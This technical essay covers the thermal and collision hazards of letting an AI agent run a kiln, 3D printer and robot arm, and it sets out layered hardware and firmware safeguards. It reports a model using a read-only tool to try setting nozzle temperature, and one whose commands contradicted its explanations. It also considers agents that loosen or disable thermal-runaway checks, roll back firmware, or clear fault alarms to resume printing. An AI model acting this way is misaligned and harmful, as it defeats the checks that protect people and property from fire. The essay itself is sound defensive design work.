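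The dangerous case is a thermocouple that still works but has slipped out of the chamber, so the controller keeps heating at full power. An over-temperature check is useless here because the reading never gets near the setpoint. E-1 may help, because it stops the firing if the temperature rises by less than 12 °F (6.7 °C) an hour for 22.5 minutes while the program is heating the kiln. This is soon enough, since in 22.5 minutes at full power the model kiln would go from room temperature to 190 °C, or from 1,000 to 1,066 °C.

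But the air beside a hot kiln could warm faster than this low threshold, so a thermocouple hanging there could pass the check repeatedly while the chamber overheats. From a cold start, the model kiln exceeds 1,300 °C after more than five hours, and the display shows a plausible reading the whole time.

### Wrong numbers and endless schedules

The recipe for the ceramic samples calls for 1,000 °C, which is 1,832 °F. If the agent sends 1,832 to a controller that works in Celsius, the kiln runs at full power towards a temperature it can't reach. The reading stays below the setpoint, so no over-temperature check trips. The model kiln takes about two hours and ten minutes to heat from 1,000 °C to 1,300 °C. The slow-heating check would trip only near 1,600 °C, long after the damage. The opposite mistake, sending 1,000 to a controller set to Fahrenheit, heats the kiln to only 538 °C and leaves the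 samples underfired.

This confusion can easily happen because the same number can mean two temperatures on the same machine. One controller manual on Manuals.Online, for example, lists a section on choosing between a Fahrenheit and a Celsius display. The agent's tool call should include the unit, and the translating program should read the controller's display setting before it sends anything. A maximum setpoint in the controller, matched to the kiln, would also block a request for 1,832.

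Temperature differences are a separate source of error because they convert between Fahrenheit and Celsius without the 32-degree offset. The older Skutt manual describes an alarm at 100 °F above the setpoint and wrongly gives that difference as 38 °C, which is the conversion for a reading of 100 °F. The correct figure is 56 °C, as given in a manual for another controller on ManualsOnline. An agent that learned from the Skutt error and converted a 30 °C margin to 86 °F would actually allow 48 °C.

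A kiln can keep heating indefinitely even if every setpoint is correct. This can happen if the agent sends a single setpoint and then loses contact with the controller. The display looks the same as it would during a normal hold. The simplest remedy is to load the whole schedule into the controller before the firing starts, including the step that turns the heat off.

A timer makes a good backup if it cuts the power supply rather than the control circuit. One contributor to Ihde's thread had put his control circuit on a cheap household timer that allowed heating only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and it had saved him several times. Another pointed out that cutting the control circuit does nothing when the relay has seized, and suggested a timer that operates a contactor in the supply.

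### Containment, from weakest to strongest

#### Error codes

A Skutt kiln displays E-2, the code for a stuck relay, when the reading has been 50 °F (28 °C) above the hold temperature for 18 seconds. In the worked example, that happens about 15 minutes after the relay welds. The controller then tries to stop the firing by signaling the relay to open, but a welded relay can't open. E-2 is therefore useful as an alarm, but the heat stays on unless the controller has another relay to open or someone cuts the power.

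The codes E-1 to E-5 and E-d work only if the error-code setting is on, according to *Kiln Controller Troubleshooting* by Bartlett Instrument, which makes kiln controllers. New Mexico Clay's *What Are Skutt Kiln Error Codes?* explains that artists sometimes turn the codes off for techniques that would trigger false alarms, such as raking molten glass. Someone has to check this setting on any second-hand kiln before an agent operates it, and the agent should not be able to change the setting.

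Even with every code turned on, manufacturers do not rely on the controller for protection. Romanoff's *TouchControl manual* (2026), for a current touchscreen controller, states that "it is not a safety device" and tells owners always to supervise the kiln. An agent that fires the kiln at night in an empty room violates that instruction, and the protections outside the controller have to make up for the lack of supervision.

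It is safer to keep the commercial controller and let the agent send it schedules than to replace it with a small computer that the agent can program freely. Digitalfire advises caution with home-built controllers because they often ignore stuck relays and bad thermocouple readings, which commercial controllers handle. Home-built controllers also lack safety certification, which can affect fire insurance.

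#### A second contactor in series

*How often do you change relays on your kilns* suggests adding a backup in case a relay welds shut. This can be either one master relay that can carry the kiln's whole current or an extra relay in line with each existing one, driven by the controller's safety output. The extra relay closes once at the start of a firing and opens once at the end, so its contacts hardly wear.

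This arrangement is cheap and protects against the most common way for a kiln to stay on. But one controller operates both contactors, using readings from one thermocouple. If the thermocouple slips out of the kiln or the controller freezes with its outputs on, both contactors stay closed.

To catch a hidden fault in either contactor, the builder can have the controller open each one in turn at the start of a firing and use a current sensor to check that the current stops both times. The two contactors also should not share a hot control box, because heat that welds one could weld the other. Skutt warns that room temperatures above 41 °C can damage relays.

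#### An independent limit

On the bench, the independent limit's thermocouple goes through a separate hole in the kiln wall and is clamped so that it can't slip out. The limit has its own contactor, which needs a steady current to stay closed, so a broken wire or a failed limit device opens it. A break in the thermocouple must also open it. After a trip, the contactor stays open until a person resets it by hand.

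If the hottest firing is 1,220 °C, a limit at 1,250 °C leaves room for normal overshoot and trips about 16 minutes after the relay welds. A limit 100 K above the firing temperature would take almost an hour to trip. But if a runaway starts during a 1,000 °C firing, it lasts about 103 minutes before the 1,250 °C limit trips, so the limit protects the kiln and the room but not the samples. Lowering the limit for each firing can protect the samples too, but a person should do this at the device. If the agent could change the limit, a single error could make both the setpoint and the limit too high.

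*Extended thermal cycling of ATLAS ITk strip modules* (Fomin, Hommels and colleagues, 2025) describes an interlock built at a physics laboratory in Cambridge so that particle detector parts could be heated and cooled overnight with nobody present. The interlock reads its own temperature sensors with a small microprocessor board and cuts mains power to the heating and cooling elements when any reading leaves the set range. The team built it for the case in which the main control system is in an unknown state while the elements still have power, the same problem that a frozen kiln controller presents.

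The main chiller was left off the interlock because the built-in switches could not safely carry its current and the chiller had its own limits. It is also important to check that the kiln's switch can carry its current, since a switch that is fine for a small laboratory supply could weld shut at 33 amps.

A limit can work without electronics. Older kilns often have a kiln sitter, which Digitalfire describes as a mechanical shut-off with a safety timer. A small ceramic cone inside the chamber softens at a known temperature, a rod resting on it drops, and a latch releases the switch. In *How often do you change relays on your kilns*, the original poster thought kiln sitters could not handle his 80-amp kiln, but the bench kiln draws less than half that current. A person has to place a new cone before each firing, which limits how much an agent can do alone.

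A program can also compare the second thermocouple, which trips the limit, with the controller's own. If the second reads 900 °C while the controller's reads 60 °C, one of them is wrong, and the program can end the firing hours before the limit would.

#### A place where the kiln can overheat

The strongest layer of protection is the kiln's placement, because it has no parts that can stick. If the kiln stands on a fireproof floor with nothing flammable near or above it, the failure of every switch may ruin the kiln without setting the room on fire. Marjon Ceramics gives a wall clearance of 18 inches (46 cm) and recommends enough ventilation to keep the room below 100 °F (38 °C) with the kiln at its maximum.

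Those figures are for normal firing. A kiln that can't switch off puts more heat into the room, up to 8 kW in the example instead of 6, so an unattended kiln should have a wider gap around it and stronger ventilation. The printer, which has plastic parts, and the arm's cables should not be next to the kiln. The isolating switch should be beside the room's door, so that someone can reach it without approaching the kiln. After the power is off, the model kiln takes about 12 hours to cool from 1,220 to 50 °C.

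### What NFPA 86 requires

The best-known written rule for independent limits is in NFPA 86, the US National Fire Protection Association's standard for ovens and furnaces. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2019) lists clause 8.3.1.4 among the additions in the 2019 edition. The clause requires all sensors and final elements of safety functions to be independent of those used for normal operation. A final element is the part that cuts off the heat, such as a fuel valve or a contactor. The rule therefore excludes a limit that shares the controller's thermocouple or works by opening the controller's own relay.

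The clause belongs to the rules for managing burners, so it applies most directly to furnaces that burn fuel. The same edition also applies the idea to overheating. It requires tanks of hot oil used to quench metal parts to have an over-temperature controller that is independent of the ordinary one and set at least 28 °C below the oil's flash point. The builder of an electric furnace should look at the sections on excess-temperature interlocks and on electrical heating, which are listed separately in the contents of the 2023 edition on Standards.ie.

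The 2019 rules on programmable controllers are also relevant to an agent, although they too concern combustion. They require access to safety functions to be separate from all other access, restrict who may change the safety logic, and forbid using a programmable controller in place of a manual emergency switch. Giving an agent general write access to the machine's controller would break the rule on separate access, even if the agent never sent a command.

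The current edition of NFPA's *Standard for Ovens and Furnaces* (2026) is the 2027 edition, published in May 2026. Anyone designing to the standard should take the exact wording from this edition, since clauses can move or change between editions.

Many kilns fall outside the standard. NFPA defines the ovens it covers at ordinary pressure as heated enclosures for the commercial and industrial processing of materials, which leaves out a potter's kiln at home. The exclusions given by GlobalSpec also include electric arc furnaces, furnaces that burn coal, and listed equipment (certified by a recognised testing organisation) with a total heat input of up to 150,000 Btu an hour (44 kW). The 8 kW bench kiln is far below that limit, so it would be exempt if it were listed. A furnace that a company's engineers built themselves would not qualify for this exemption, however small it was.

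The exemption does not address whether a small kiln needs an independent limit. The relay contacts in a certified 8 kW kiln can still weld shut, and the kiln is certified on the assumption that the owner follows the manual, which usually means staying nearby.

### Language models as temperature controllers

Two research groups have tried giving a language model the firmware's job of regulating the heat, on heaters too weak to hurt anyone.

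Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used two small laboratory heaters, each limited to 0.3 W, with a fan blowing on one of them to imitate a fault. A language model had to keep their average temperature at a target. In each cycle, it read the temperatures and proposed a power for each heater for the next 30 seconds. Other agents checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target and whether the power was within limits. If either check failed, they sent the proposal back for revision.

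On the real heaters, a cycle took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running at their previous setting during each cycle, so the temperatures had changed by the time the model's answer arrived. This led to more revisions and longer delays. The researchers then built a simulation and paused it for a fixed 30-second planning interval while the model worked. This made the models easier to compare, although real heaters keep running while a model works.

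The models were compared with a PID controller, the standard automatic method, which corrects according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

| Controller | Average error, real heaters (°C) | Average error, simulation (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.29 |
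| LLaMA-3.2 | not tested | 1.88 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | not tested | 2.12 |

Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar to PID control. That is fair for the real heaters, but in the simulation the best language model had three times the error of PID, a formula that runs on a very cheap chip. They conclude that PID remains the best choice where response time matters and that language models fit better as supervisors or advisers.

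Some of the models' mistakes were about physics. One model gave both heaters equal power although one heater was already hotter, and another model ignored heat loss. An agent that ignored heat loss in the bench kiln at 1,220 °C would expect full power to raise the temperature by 8 K a minute instead of 2 K. The delays matter less for a kiln, which gains only about 2.4 K in 73 seconds at that temperature, even at full power.

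Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a box of about 150 litres with a heater and fans. Every 60 seconds for about six hours, the model received the box temperature, the room temperature and the setpoint. It returned a heater power between 0 and 1, a fan command and a short explanation. The instructions stated that the heater warms the box and the fan cools it.

Qwen-3 (14 billion parameters) did best, with an average error of 0.086 °C. GPT-4o and Mistral (7 billion) also had average errors below 1 °C. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 (1 billion) and Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion), left the box several degrees too cold for most of the run.

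The most worrying result came from a simple check with the box at 25 °C and the setpoint at 20 °C. Phi-4 Mini turned the heater to full power, with the explanation that this would reduce the temperature. It did so again when instructed to use the fan as little as possible. In the ordinary version of the check, Gemma-3 produced the same wrong explanation but correctly left the heater off. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o kept the heater off in every version.

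GPT-4o's commands did not always match its explanations, though. In one ten-minute plan, with the box about 1.5 °C too warm, it wrote that it would reduce the heater to zero but commanded half power with the fan on. This contradicts Østensen and colleagues' rating of the larger models as always coherent in their experiments. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the command is correct.

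Changing the priorities in the instructions also caused problems. When the instructions put saving the fan ahead of matching the setpoint, Mistral almost stopped using the fan, kept the heater on at a nearly constant level, and let the temperature climb. When they put saving the heater first, it tried to warm the box with the fan and missed the setpoint by 6.5 °C on average. Telling an agent to fire a kiln "as fast as possible" sets priorities in the same way.

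These results apply only partly to current models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are years old, the others are small, and the strongest models of late 2026 are very unlikely to treat a heater as a way to cool a box. The gap between Phi-4 Mini and Qwen-3 shows how quickly such mistakes disappear. But small models are still attractive for a bench because they run locally and keep working when the internet connection drops. The 25-to-20-degree check takes a minute and is worth running on any small model before using it.

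A better model can't remove the delay of a remote call or open a welded relay, but a simulator can help it plan. When Østensen and colleagues let Qwen-3 try out its plans on a heat model of the box before acting, it controlled the temperature more smoothly and used less heat. On the bench, the same heat equation could check a proposed firing schedule before the kiln starts, while the firmware still does the switching. An agent that confuses heating and cooling would then produce a wrong setpoint, which the independent limit catches only if it goes above 1,250 °C.

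## Thermal faults in 3D printers

The printer's nozzle can get 30 K too hot in 19 seconds, while the kiln's chamber takes at least ten minutes to do so when its relay welds shut. Printer firmware therefore checks its own heaters, and these checks work well when a temperature sensor falls out. They cannot cut the power when the switch that feeds the heater has failed, and they cannot detect a damaged cable or a charred power board.

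### The parts that heat

A desktop printer melts plastic filament in a small metal block and pushes it out through the nozzle. The block holds a heater cartridge (a resistor in a metal cylinder) and a thermistor (a temperature sensor whose resistance falls as it warms). The heated bed under the print has its own heater and thermistor. For PLA, the most common plastic, the nozzle runs at about 210 °C and the bed at about 60 °C. The firmware turns each heater on and off through a power transistor, which acts as an electronic switch.

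In the classic thermal fault, the thermistor slips out of the heater block and the firmware keeps heating, as a kiln controller does when its thermocouple slips out.

The heater can also slip out of its block. Hackaday's *3D Printer Halts And Catches Fire* (2018) describes a fire in an Anet A8, a cheap printer, that started after the heater cartridge came free and touched a plastic fan part. The thermistor stayed in the block, where its reading no longer responded to the heater, and the firmware had no check for this. In the comments, an employee of the printer maker Ultimaker suggests that such fires tend to begin when the print comes off the bed, sticks to the nozzle and grows into a blob. The blob pushes on the heater's wires until the cartridge slides out and ignites the plastic around it.

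Fabbaloo's *Understanding Thermal Runaway* (2025) recounts a fatal fire involving the same printer model. The printer ignited hairspray, which people use to make prints stick to the bed, and then a store of magician's flash paper. The house burned down and someone died of smoke inhalation.

### How fast the nozzle overheats

The heat equation for the kiln also applies to the nozzle, with much smaller values. The bench printer's heater supplies 40 W. The block needs 15 J to warm by one degree and loses 0.08 W for each degree above a room temperature of 20 °C.

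Holding the block at 210 °C takes 0.08 W/K × 190 K = 15.2 W. If the heater goes to its full power of 40 W, the extra 24.8 W initially warms the block by 24.8 W ÷ 15 J/K = 1.65 K per second. After *t* seconds, the block is 310 × (1 − e^(−*t*/187.5)) K above 210 °C.

| Time at full power | Block temperature |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 223 °C |
| 30 seconds | 256 °C |
| 40 seconds | 270 °C |
| 1 minute | 295 °C |
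| 3 minutes | 401 °C |
| No limit | 520 °C |

Many cheap printers have a PTFE liner in the hot part of the nozzle. PTFE starts to break down and give off toxic fumes at around 260 °C, which this block reaches after 33 seconds.

An agent that checks the temperature every half minute cannot be relied on to stop a runaway heater. It could read 210 °C just before the fault and 256 °C at the next check. If that second request fails, the next reading is 295 °C. Lydon's *I Wrote an MCP Server for My 3D Printer* describes a request that timed out after eight seconds while the printer was deep in a 19-hour job. If the thermistor has fallen out, checking more often doesn't help either, because the agent gets the same false reading as the firmware.

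While a printer waits for its nozzle to heat, it may not accept new commands from a connected computer, including a remote shutdown, according to Marlin's reference page for the heating command *M109*. An optional feature lets the computer interrupt the wait, but only if someone has already enabled it.

### The checks in the firmware

Marlin is open-source firmware that runs on most budget printers. Marlin's *Configuration_adv.h* (2020), the settings file for a common Creality model, gives the limits for two of the three nozzle checks:

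1. After a command raises the target, the reading must rise by at least 2 °C within 40 seconds.
2. Once the reading has reached the target, it must not stay more than 4 °C below it for longer than 40 seconds.
3. The reading must lie between a fixed minimum and maximum.

The third check detects faulty wiring. PrintPal's *MINTEMP and MAXTEMP errors* explains that a broken thermistor circuit gives an impossibly cold reading and a short circuit gives an impossibly hot one. When any of the checks fails, the firmware switches off every heater and halts the printer until someone resets it or turns it off and on again.

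The first check gives the bed 60 seconds to warm by 2 °C, and the second allows it to stay more than 2 °C below the target for 20 seconds. PrintPal's *Thermal runaway on a 3D printer* lists all these values as the current defaults. Older guides give 20 seconds for the nozzle's warm-up, which was the default until Lahteine doubled it to 40 seconds in *Misc. config cleanup*. Settings for individual printers can differ more. An older Marlin example file for the Anet A6 allowed the nozzle to stay 10 °C too cold for 60 seconds.

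The warm-up check detects a fault that the earliest version of the protection missed. *Edit thermal runaway description*, an early change to the settings file, warned that the countdown began only after the nozzle had reached its target temperature, so a thermistor that was already disconnected at the start went undetected. With the current check, if the thermistor is hanging in the air from the start, Marlin stops heating when the example block is at only about 116 °C. If the thermistor falls out during a print, the block reaches about 270 °C.

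Klipper, another open-source firmware, reacts faster the further the temperature reading is below the target (O'Connor, 2018, *verify_heater.py*). Once a second, it measures how far the reading is below a threshold set 5 °C under the target and adds that amount to a running total. The printer shuts down when the total reaches 120. A reading 11 °C below the target adds 6 each second and causes a shutdown in 20 seconds, while a reading 65 °C below adds 60 each second and causes one in two seconds. The total resets to zero when the reading returns to the target. During warm-up, the nozzle must gain 2 °C in 20 seconds and the bed 2 °C in 60 seconds.

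RepRapFirmware, which runs on Duet control boards, compares each heater with a thermal model that the owner calibrates. Duet3D's *Heater faults* gives the defaults. While the heater is warming up, the firmware raises a fault if the temperature rises at less than 75% of the predicted rate for more than five seconds. Once the heater is at temperature, the firmware raises a fault if the reading is more than 15 °C from the target for more than five seconds. It also blocks any command for a target above a separate limit, normally 290 °C.

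Prusa's limits are looser. Prusa's *Thermal Runaway* gives a limit of 15 °C for 45 seconds on its older printers, and PrintPal lists a 12 °C drop without recovery in 60 seconds for the newer MK4. The table shows how all these rules apply to the example nozzle when its thermistor falls out at 210 °C, assuming that the thermistor cools within a few seconds and the heater goes straight to full power.

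| Firmware | Rule once the nozzle is at temperature | Block temperature at shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Klipper | Running total reaches 120 | Under 220 °C |
| RepRapFirmware | More than 15 °C off for 5 s | About 220 °C |
| Marlin | More than 4 °C low for 40 s | About 270 °C |
| Prusa, older | More than 15 °C low for 45 s | About 275 °C |
| Prusa MK4 | Drops 12 °C, no recovery in 60 s | About 295 °C |

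Any of these would probably prevent a fire from a loose thermistor. A faster check produces more false alarms, for example when a fan blows on the heater block, which can tempt people to weaken the check.

Some printers may lack such a check. Fabbaloo says that all desktop filament printers now have one, but PrintPal cites a 2021 test by the YouTuber Thomas Sanladerer in which a Voxelab Aquila kept heating in some of his simulated faults. PrintPal describes a safe way to test a printer. The owner unplugs it, disconnects the nozzle heater, then restores power and sets the nozzle to 200 °C. A protected Marlin printer stops with an error within about a minute. Pulling the thermistor out of a hot block would also work, but it creates the fault that the check is meant to catch.

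### What the checks miss

A thermistor that has slipped only partly out is harder to detect. A Hackaday reader describes a case in which the thermistor hung a millimetre or two away from the heater block, and the heater cartridge glowed red while the firmware reported 180 °C.

Suppose the bench printer's thermistor has worked loose between prints and picks up only 60% of the block's rise above room temperature. The reading climbs more slowly than usual but easily gains 2 °C in 40 seconds. The firmware then holds the displayed temperature at 210 °C while the block is at 337 °C, and neither Marlin's nor Klipper's checks trip. The only sign of the fault is that the heater draws 25 W instead of 15 W.

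A model-based check could catch this. The example block should warm by about 2.7 °C per second at first, but the loose thermistor shows 1.6. That is below RepRapFirmware's threshold, which would be about 1.75 after a small allowance that Duet3D adds to the 75% rule. The check only works if the owner calibrated the model while the thermistor was seated properly.

A temperature reading can also get stuck. If it stays one degree below the target, the controller slowly raises the heater's power, but the error remains within every safety margin. Marlin has a check for this, but it is experimental and off by default.

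A loose heater affects the temperature reading much as a loose thermistor does, but leaves less time to cut the power. Outside the block, a cartridge might need only 2 J to warm by 1 °C. It would heat up by almost 20 °C a second at first and could glow before Marlin's 40-second check finished. Securing the cartridge is therefore better protection than a faster check. Several Hackaday readers found that vibration and repeated heating loosen the small screw that holds it, and one recommends a block that clamps the cartridge instead.

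The most serious gap is that firmware cannot turn off a heater whose transistor has failed in the "on" position. In *Hotend refuses to stop heating*, Jeffopentax describes a printer that began heating its nozzle as soon as it was switched on, with no job loaded. The thermistor read correctly, but lowering the target temperature had no effect. After about a minute the firmware reported that the nozzle had passed its maximum temperature, but it could not stop the current. Replacing the control board fixed the problem. Another commenter in the discussion guesses that 99% of printers cannot shut down their own power supply in such a case, and few cheap printers have a second switch to cut the power.

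A heater can also stay on when its transistor is large enough. In *Hotend heat MOSFET on constantly after initial test*, the owner had connected a 40 W heater like the one in the example to a transistor rated for 7 amps. The heater overshot its target, and then the power stayed on even when the owner disabled the output in the settings. The heater's resistance was 10 ohms instead of the expected 14, so at 24 V it drew 2.4 amps, about a third of the transistor's rating, and gave 58 W. The extra power would make the example block overheat 70% faster.

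Marlin and Klipper have no rule for a reading that is moderately too high, so they don't respond until it reaches the maximum temperature. If the maximum is 290 °C, the example nozzle reaches it 56 seconds after the transistor fails. The firmware then halts, but the heater block keeps heating towards 520 °C.

Beds fail in the same way. In *Duet Maestro Bed heating uncontrolled*, the user NTX9 found that the bed's wires had shorted against its aluminium plate and destroyed the transistor, after which the bed heated uncontrollably. NTX9 thought the board should have had a fuse. The board's designer, dc42, replied that fuses are usually too slow to protect a transistor. Another participant added that an electrical fuse cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted heating, since a bed normally warms up at close to full power.

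### Containment in hardware

The designer advises either choosing a bed heater that cannot get dangerously hot even if it never switches off, or putting a thermal cutout in series with it. The first option relies on the heat equation, by which a heater stuck on settles at room temperature plus *P*/*G*. Suppose the bench printer's bed has a 240 W heater (*P*), needs 400 J to warm by one degree and loses 1.1 W for each degree above room temperature (*G*). Stuck on in a 20 °C room, it settles at 238 °C. With a 110 W heater it could not exceed 120 °C, but it would take almost ten minutes to reach 100 °C instead of under three.

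#### Heaters that limit themselves

The resistance of some heaters rises with temperature, so they draw less power as they get hotter. At 24 V, a 14.4-ohm heater produces 40 W. If its resistance has risen to 18.9 ohms at 400 °C, it produces 30.4 W. The example block loses heat at the same rate at that temperature, so it gets no hotter.

Bambu Lab, a large printer maker, relies on its ceramic heater's built-in temperature limit. After a YouTuber called Nero3D tested its printers in a livestream, people online concluded that the printers had no runaway protection. Bambu Lab replied in *Thermal Runaway* that the heater cannot take the nozzle above about 400 °C, even if the thermistor is out and the software fails. The company says the filament would smoke, but the nozzle would not get hot enough to cause a fire or permanently damage the printer.

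Software also compares the temperature reading with a thermal model and, if the two disagree, cuts the power after three minutes. The company chose the long delay because an owner might have removed the block's insulating sleeve, or be clearing a clog with metal tools that draw heat away. It promised to shorten the delay, but PrintPal lists the current limits as unpublished, so an owner can't easily tell whether the company has done so.

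A self-limiting heater is good protection because it works even when the transistor has failed. The claim "not hot enough to cause a fire" is much stronger, and it rests on the company's own tests. It may well be true of the printer's own materials, but paper can ignite far below 400 °C. Nero3D's viewers had reason to worry about the delay too, because an ordinary 40 W heater in the example block would also reach about 400 °C in three minutes.

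#### Fuses, relays and smoke detectors

A Hackaday reader who used to repair photocopiers points out that they have long had thermal fuses next to their heaters. On a 3D printer, the fuse has to touch the part that will overheat. A fuse in the nozzle block won't trip if the heater cartridge has fallen out, unless the fuse is bonded to the cartridge.

A relay in the supply line can cut the power to a failed transistor. One reader's printer has a small computer that monitors the temperature and can turn off the main power supply. Another reader describes a better design by the YouTuber Ivan Miranda, who drilled a hole in the heater block for a second thermistor and connected it to a separate controller that shuts off the whole printer. This is an independent limit, like the one on the kiln, and it needs to act within seconds.

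Smoke detection is the slowest of these protections, but it covers the most causes. One reader fitted a carbon monoxide sensor that switches off the power, so the printer at least stops adding energy to anything already smouldering.

| Protection | Thermistor falls out | Heater falls out | Transistor stuck on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks | Cut the power | May be too late | Report it but can't cut the power |
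| Self-limiting heater | Limits the temperature | Limits the temperature | Limits the temperature |
| Thermal fuse in the block | Cuts the power | No effect | Cuts the power |
| Second thermistor in the block, own relay | Cuts the power | No effect | Cuts the power |
| Smoke detector with mains relay | Cuts the power after smoke | Cuts the power after smoke | Cuts the power after smoke |

A second thermistor and a smoke detector work well together on an unattended printer, because the smoke detector can detect a loose heater that the thermistor misses. The printer should also stand on something that can't burn, such as a concrete slab, with no hairspray nearby.

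### Faults outside the control loop

A printer can start a fire while every temperature reading is normal, because a loose or corroded connector also generates heat. The bench printer's bed draws 10 amps at 24 V, so a contact resistance of 0.1 ohms produces 10 W of heat inside a plastic plug. Another Hackaday reader found a brown spot on the side of a bed connector that was still firmly attached and had caused no trouble.

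The first of two thermal faults in the Bambu Lab A1 was in the cable to its heated bed, which could short-circuit when bent or damaged, and then spark or burn through its insulation. *Bambu Lab Recalls A1 3D Printers* (2024), a notice from the US product safety regulator, CPSC, covers about 12,800 printers. The company had received 19 reports of damaged cables, or about one for every 670 printers. One of the cables had sparked, and no injuries were reported. The printers had been on sale only from December 2023 to January 2024, so the cables had little time to wear.

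The second fault is still in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Reports of the previously-recalled Bambu Lab 3D printer being a fire hazard* covers a complaint by Grant Posner, who runs a printing and repair business and has seen several A1s with charred or melted cases. He traced the damage to a part on the mains power board that limits the current surge while the printer warms up. A thermal camera showed the part at 140 °C. Posner later found that it is rated for 200 °C, but he doubts that the case and nearby components can withstand the heat.

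Bambu Lab acknowledged the failures but put the rate at about 0.052%, or one printer in 1,900. It blamed mains power surges, often during thunderstorms, and said it had repaired or replaced the affected printers. It also said it knew of no fires and that a damaged part could melt nearby plastic but not ignite it. In the third quarter of 2025, it removed the part from new printers. Posner still wants a recall and advises owners to put a fireproof paving stone under the machine. The reporter opened an A1 that had printed for nearly a thousand hours and found no damage.

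The 140 °C reading proves little, since it is well within the part's rating. The charred cases are better evidence, and neither side disputes them. It is still unclear whether the damage can lead to a fire, and the only evidence that it can't is the company's own statement and the absence of reported fires. Anyone who leaves an older A1 to an agent overnight should check which power board it has. If surges are the cause, one thunderstorm could damage several printers in the same building. No firmware check would detect the damage, and the power has to be cut upstream of the board, for example through the smoke detector's relay.

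### Tools that let agents run printers

Kiln is an open-source server that connects an agent to a 3D printer. According to its description of version 1.5.0, from October 2026, an agent can go from an idea to a printed object with "zero human intervention". Kiln's guide says the owner can approve every print or let one printer run by itself for as long as they like. The server gives agents 880 tools, including an emergency stop.

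Kiln's developers say that each supported printer has a profile with its maximum temperatures, and that the server checks G-code, the command language of 3D printers, for dangerous commands. According to Kiln's documentation, the user must also approve a preview before a new print. An introductory page says that the agent cannot bypass the safety checks, even by asking to skip them.

These are sensible limits on what an agent can request. A maximum of 260 °C in the profile stops the agent from requesting 400 °C, but has no effect on a nozzle whose transistor is stuck on. The server also has a "heater watchdog", which by default cools heaters that have been idle for 30 minutes. This helps when someone forgets to turn off a nozzle, but it is far too slow to stop a runaway and can only send an "off" command. Marlin has a similar timeout, set to five minutes, that works without a connected computer,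 but someone has to enable it.

Such limits also cover only commands sent through the server. An agent that can open a terminal on the same computer may be able to send commands directly to the printer.

Lydon's home-made server for a Flashforge printer shows why the limits need to be in code. Lydon thought the server's tool for reading the printer's status could not change the nozzle temperature, but its original filter was loose enough to allow it. After twice catching the model trying to use the tool to send M104, the command that sets the nozzle temperature, Lydon restricted the tool to read-only commands. Nothing suggests that the model meant any harm.

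### Two dangerous repairs after a false alarm

Suppose a print stops on the third layer, just as the cooling fan reaches full speed, because the fan is blowing on the heater block and the heater can't keep up. The right repair is to redirect the air and fit an insulating sleeve on the block. An agent can't do either, but it may be able to change the settings.

The first dangerous repair is to loosen the thresholds. Marlin's own settings file tells users who get false alarms to increase the margin or the time. This can be reasonable for a large bed that heats slowly. PrintPal suggests raising Marlin's time for the bed from 20 seconds to 60, and says that Marlin's documentation recommends limiting the time a fault can go unnoticed to a minute or two.

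A minute or two is too long to leave a nozzle at full power. In one minute, the nozzle goes from 210 to 295 °C, while the example bed warms from 60 to 87 °C. After two minutes, the nozzle is at 357 °C.

Larger changes can make a check almost useless. Suppose an agent raises Klipper's margin from 5 to 50 °C and the warm-up time from 20 to 120 seconds. If the thermistor is hanging in the air when the next print starts, the heater block reaches about 256 °C instead of 73 °C before the printer shuts down. During a print, a reading that stays 45 °C too low never triggers the check.

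The second dangerous repair is to switch the check off. PrintPal reports that Marlin displays a safety alert when someone builds the firmware without nozzle protection, but nobody will read the alert if an agent builds the firmware. Installing an older version can have a similar effect. PrintPal notes that version 3.12 of the firmware for Prusa's MK3 printers added warnings based on a thermal model, so going back to 3.11 removes them. Kiln lists updating and rolling back printer firmware among its functions. On an unattended machine, it would be wise to let only a person do either.

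Even with the thresholds intact, an agent can get past an alarm by clearing it and printing again. After a thermal fault, Marlin needs a reset or a power cycle, but Klipper accepts a restart command, and RepRapFirmware clears heater faults with the command M562. An agent that can send either command can undo the shutdown remotely. Duet3D warns owners not to reset a heater fault without understanding its cause, which in practice means a person must inspect the thermistor, heater and fan before the nozzle heats again.

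## Stopping the arm before it reaches a person

A person walking at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving towards them at 1.0 m/s closes a one-metre gap in under 0.4 seconds. Neither the agent nor the VLA can be relied on to react that fast, so the bench needs a safeguard that detects the person and stops the arm without depending on either.

A person can walk into the exclusion zone while the arm is moving, or the arm can leave its own space. Li and colleagues warn that a VLA that misreads an instruction or hallucinates an object could steer an industrial arm into an operator's workspace. Sensors around the bench can detect a person entering, and limits in the arm's controller can restrict where it moves. Most benches need both, because a floor scanner doesn't protect someone who is outside its field but within the arm's reach.

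### Ways to keep them apart

A fence with an interlocked gate is the simplest protection. It keeps people out whatever they are wearing and however fast they move, and solid panels also catch a part that flies out of the gripper. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the arm, and some gates stay locked until the arm has stopped. People have to go through the gate every time they load the kiln, so a fence suits a bench that mostly runs unattended.

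A light curtain is a row of light beams between two posts, and the arm stops when anything breaks a beam. The curtain reacts quickly and leaves the front of the bench open for loading, but it can't detect someone who has already stepped through.

A floor scanner sweeps a laser beam across the room near the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. It keeps detecting a person who stands still. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the arm slows when a person enters a warning field and stops when they enter a smaller protective field inside it. The scanner can't detect a hand that reaches over the protective field, so that field has to be large.

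A safety-rated 3D camera monitors a volume of space, usually from above. The builder can shape this volume closely around the arm, which saves floor space. "Safety-rated" means that the device checks itself for faults and stops the machine when it finds one, and that its maker has to demonstrate how reliably it does this. An ordinary webcam with a learned person detector has no such rating, though it may look similar.

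The arm's safety-rated limits work without a sensor in the room. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists limits on joint positions, on the tool's angle, and on which side of a "safety plane" (a flat boundary in space) the arm may be. The arm slows as it approaches a boundary so that it can stop before crossing, even if the VLA commands a position on the other side. These limits don't detect people, so someone who leans across the boundary is still in danger.

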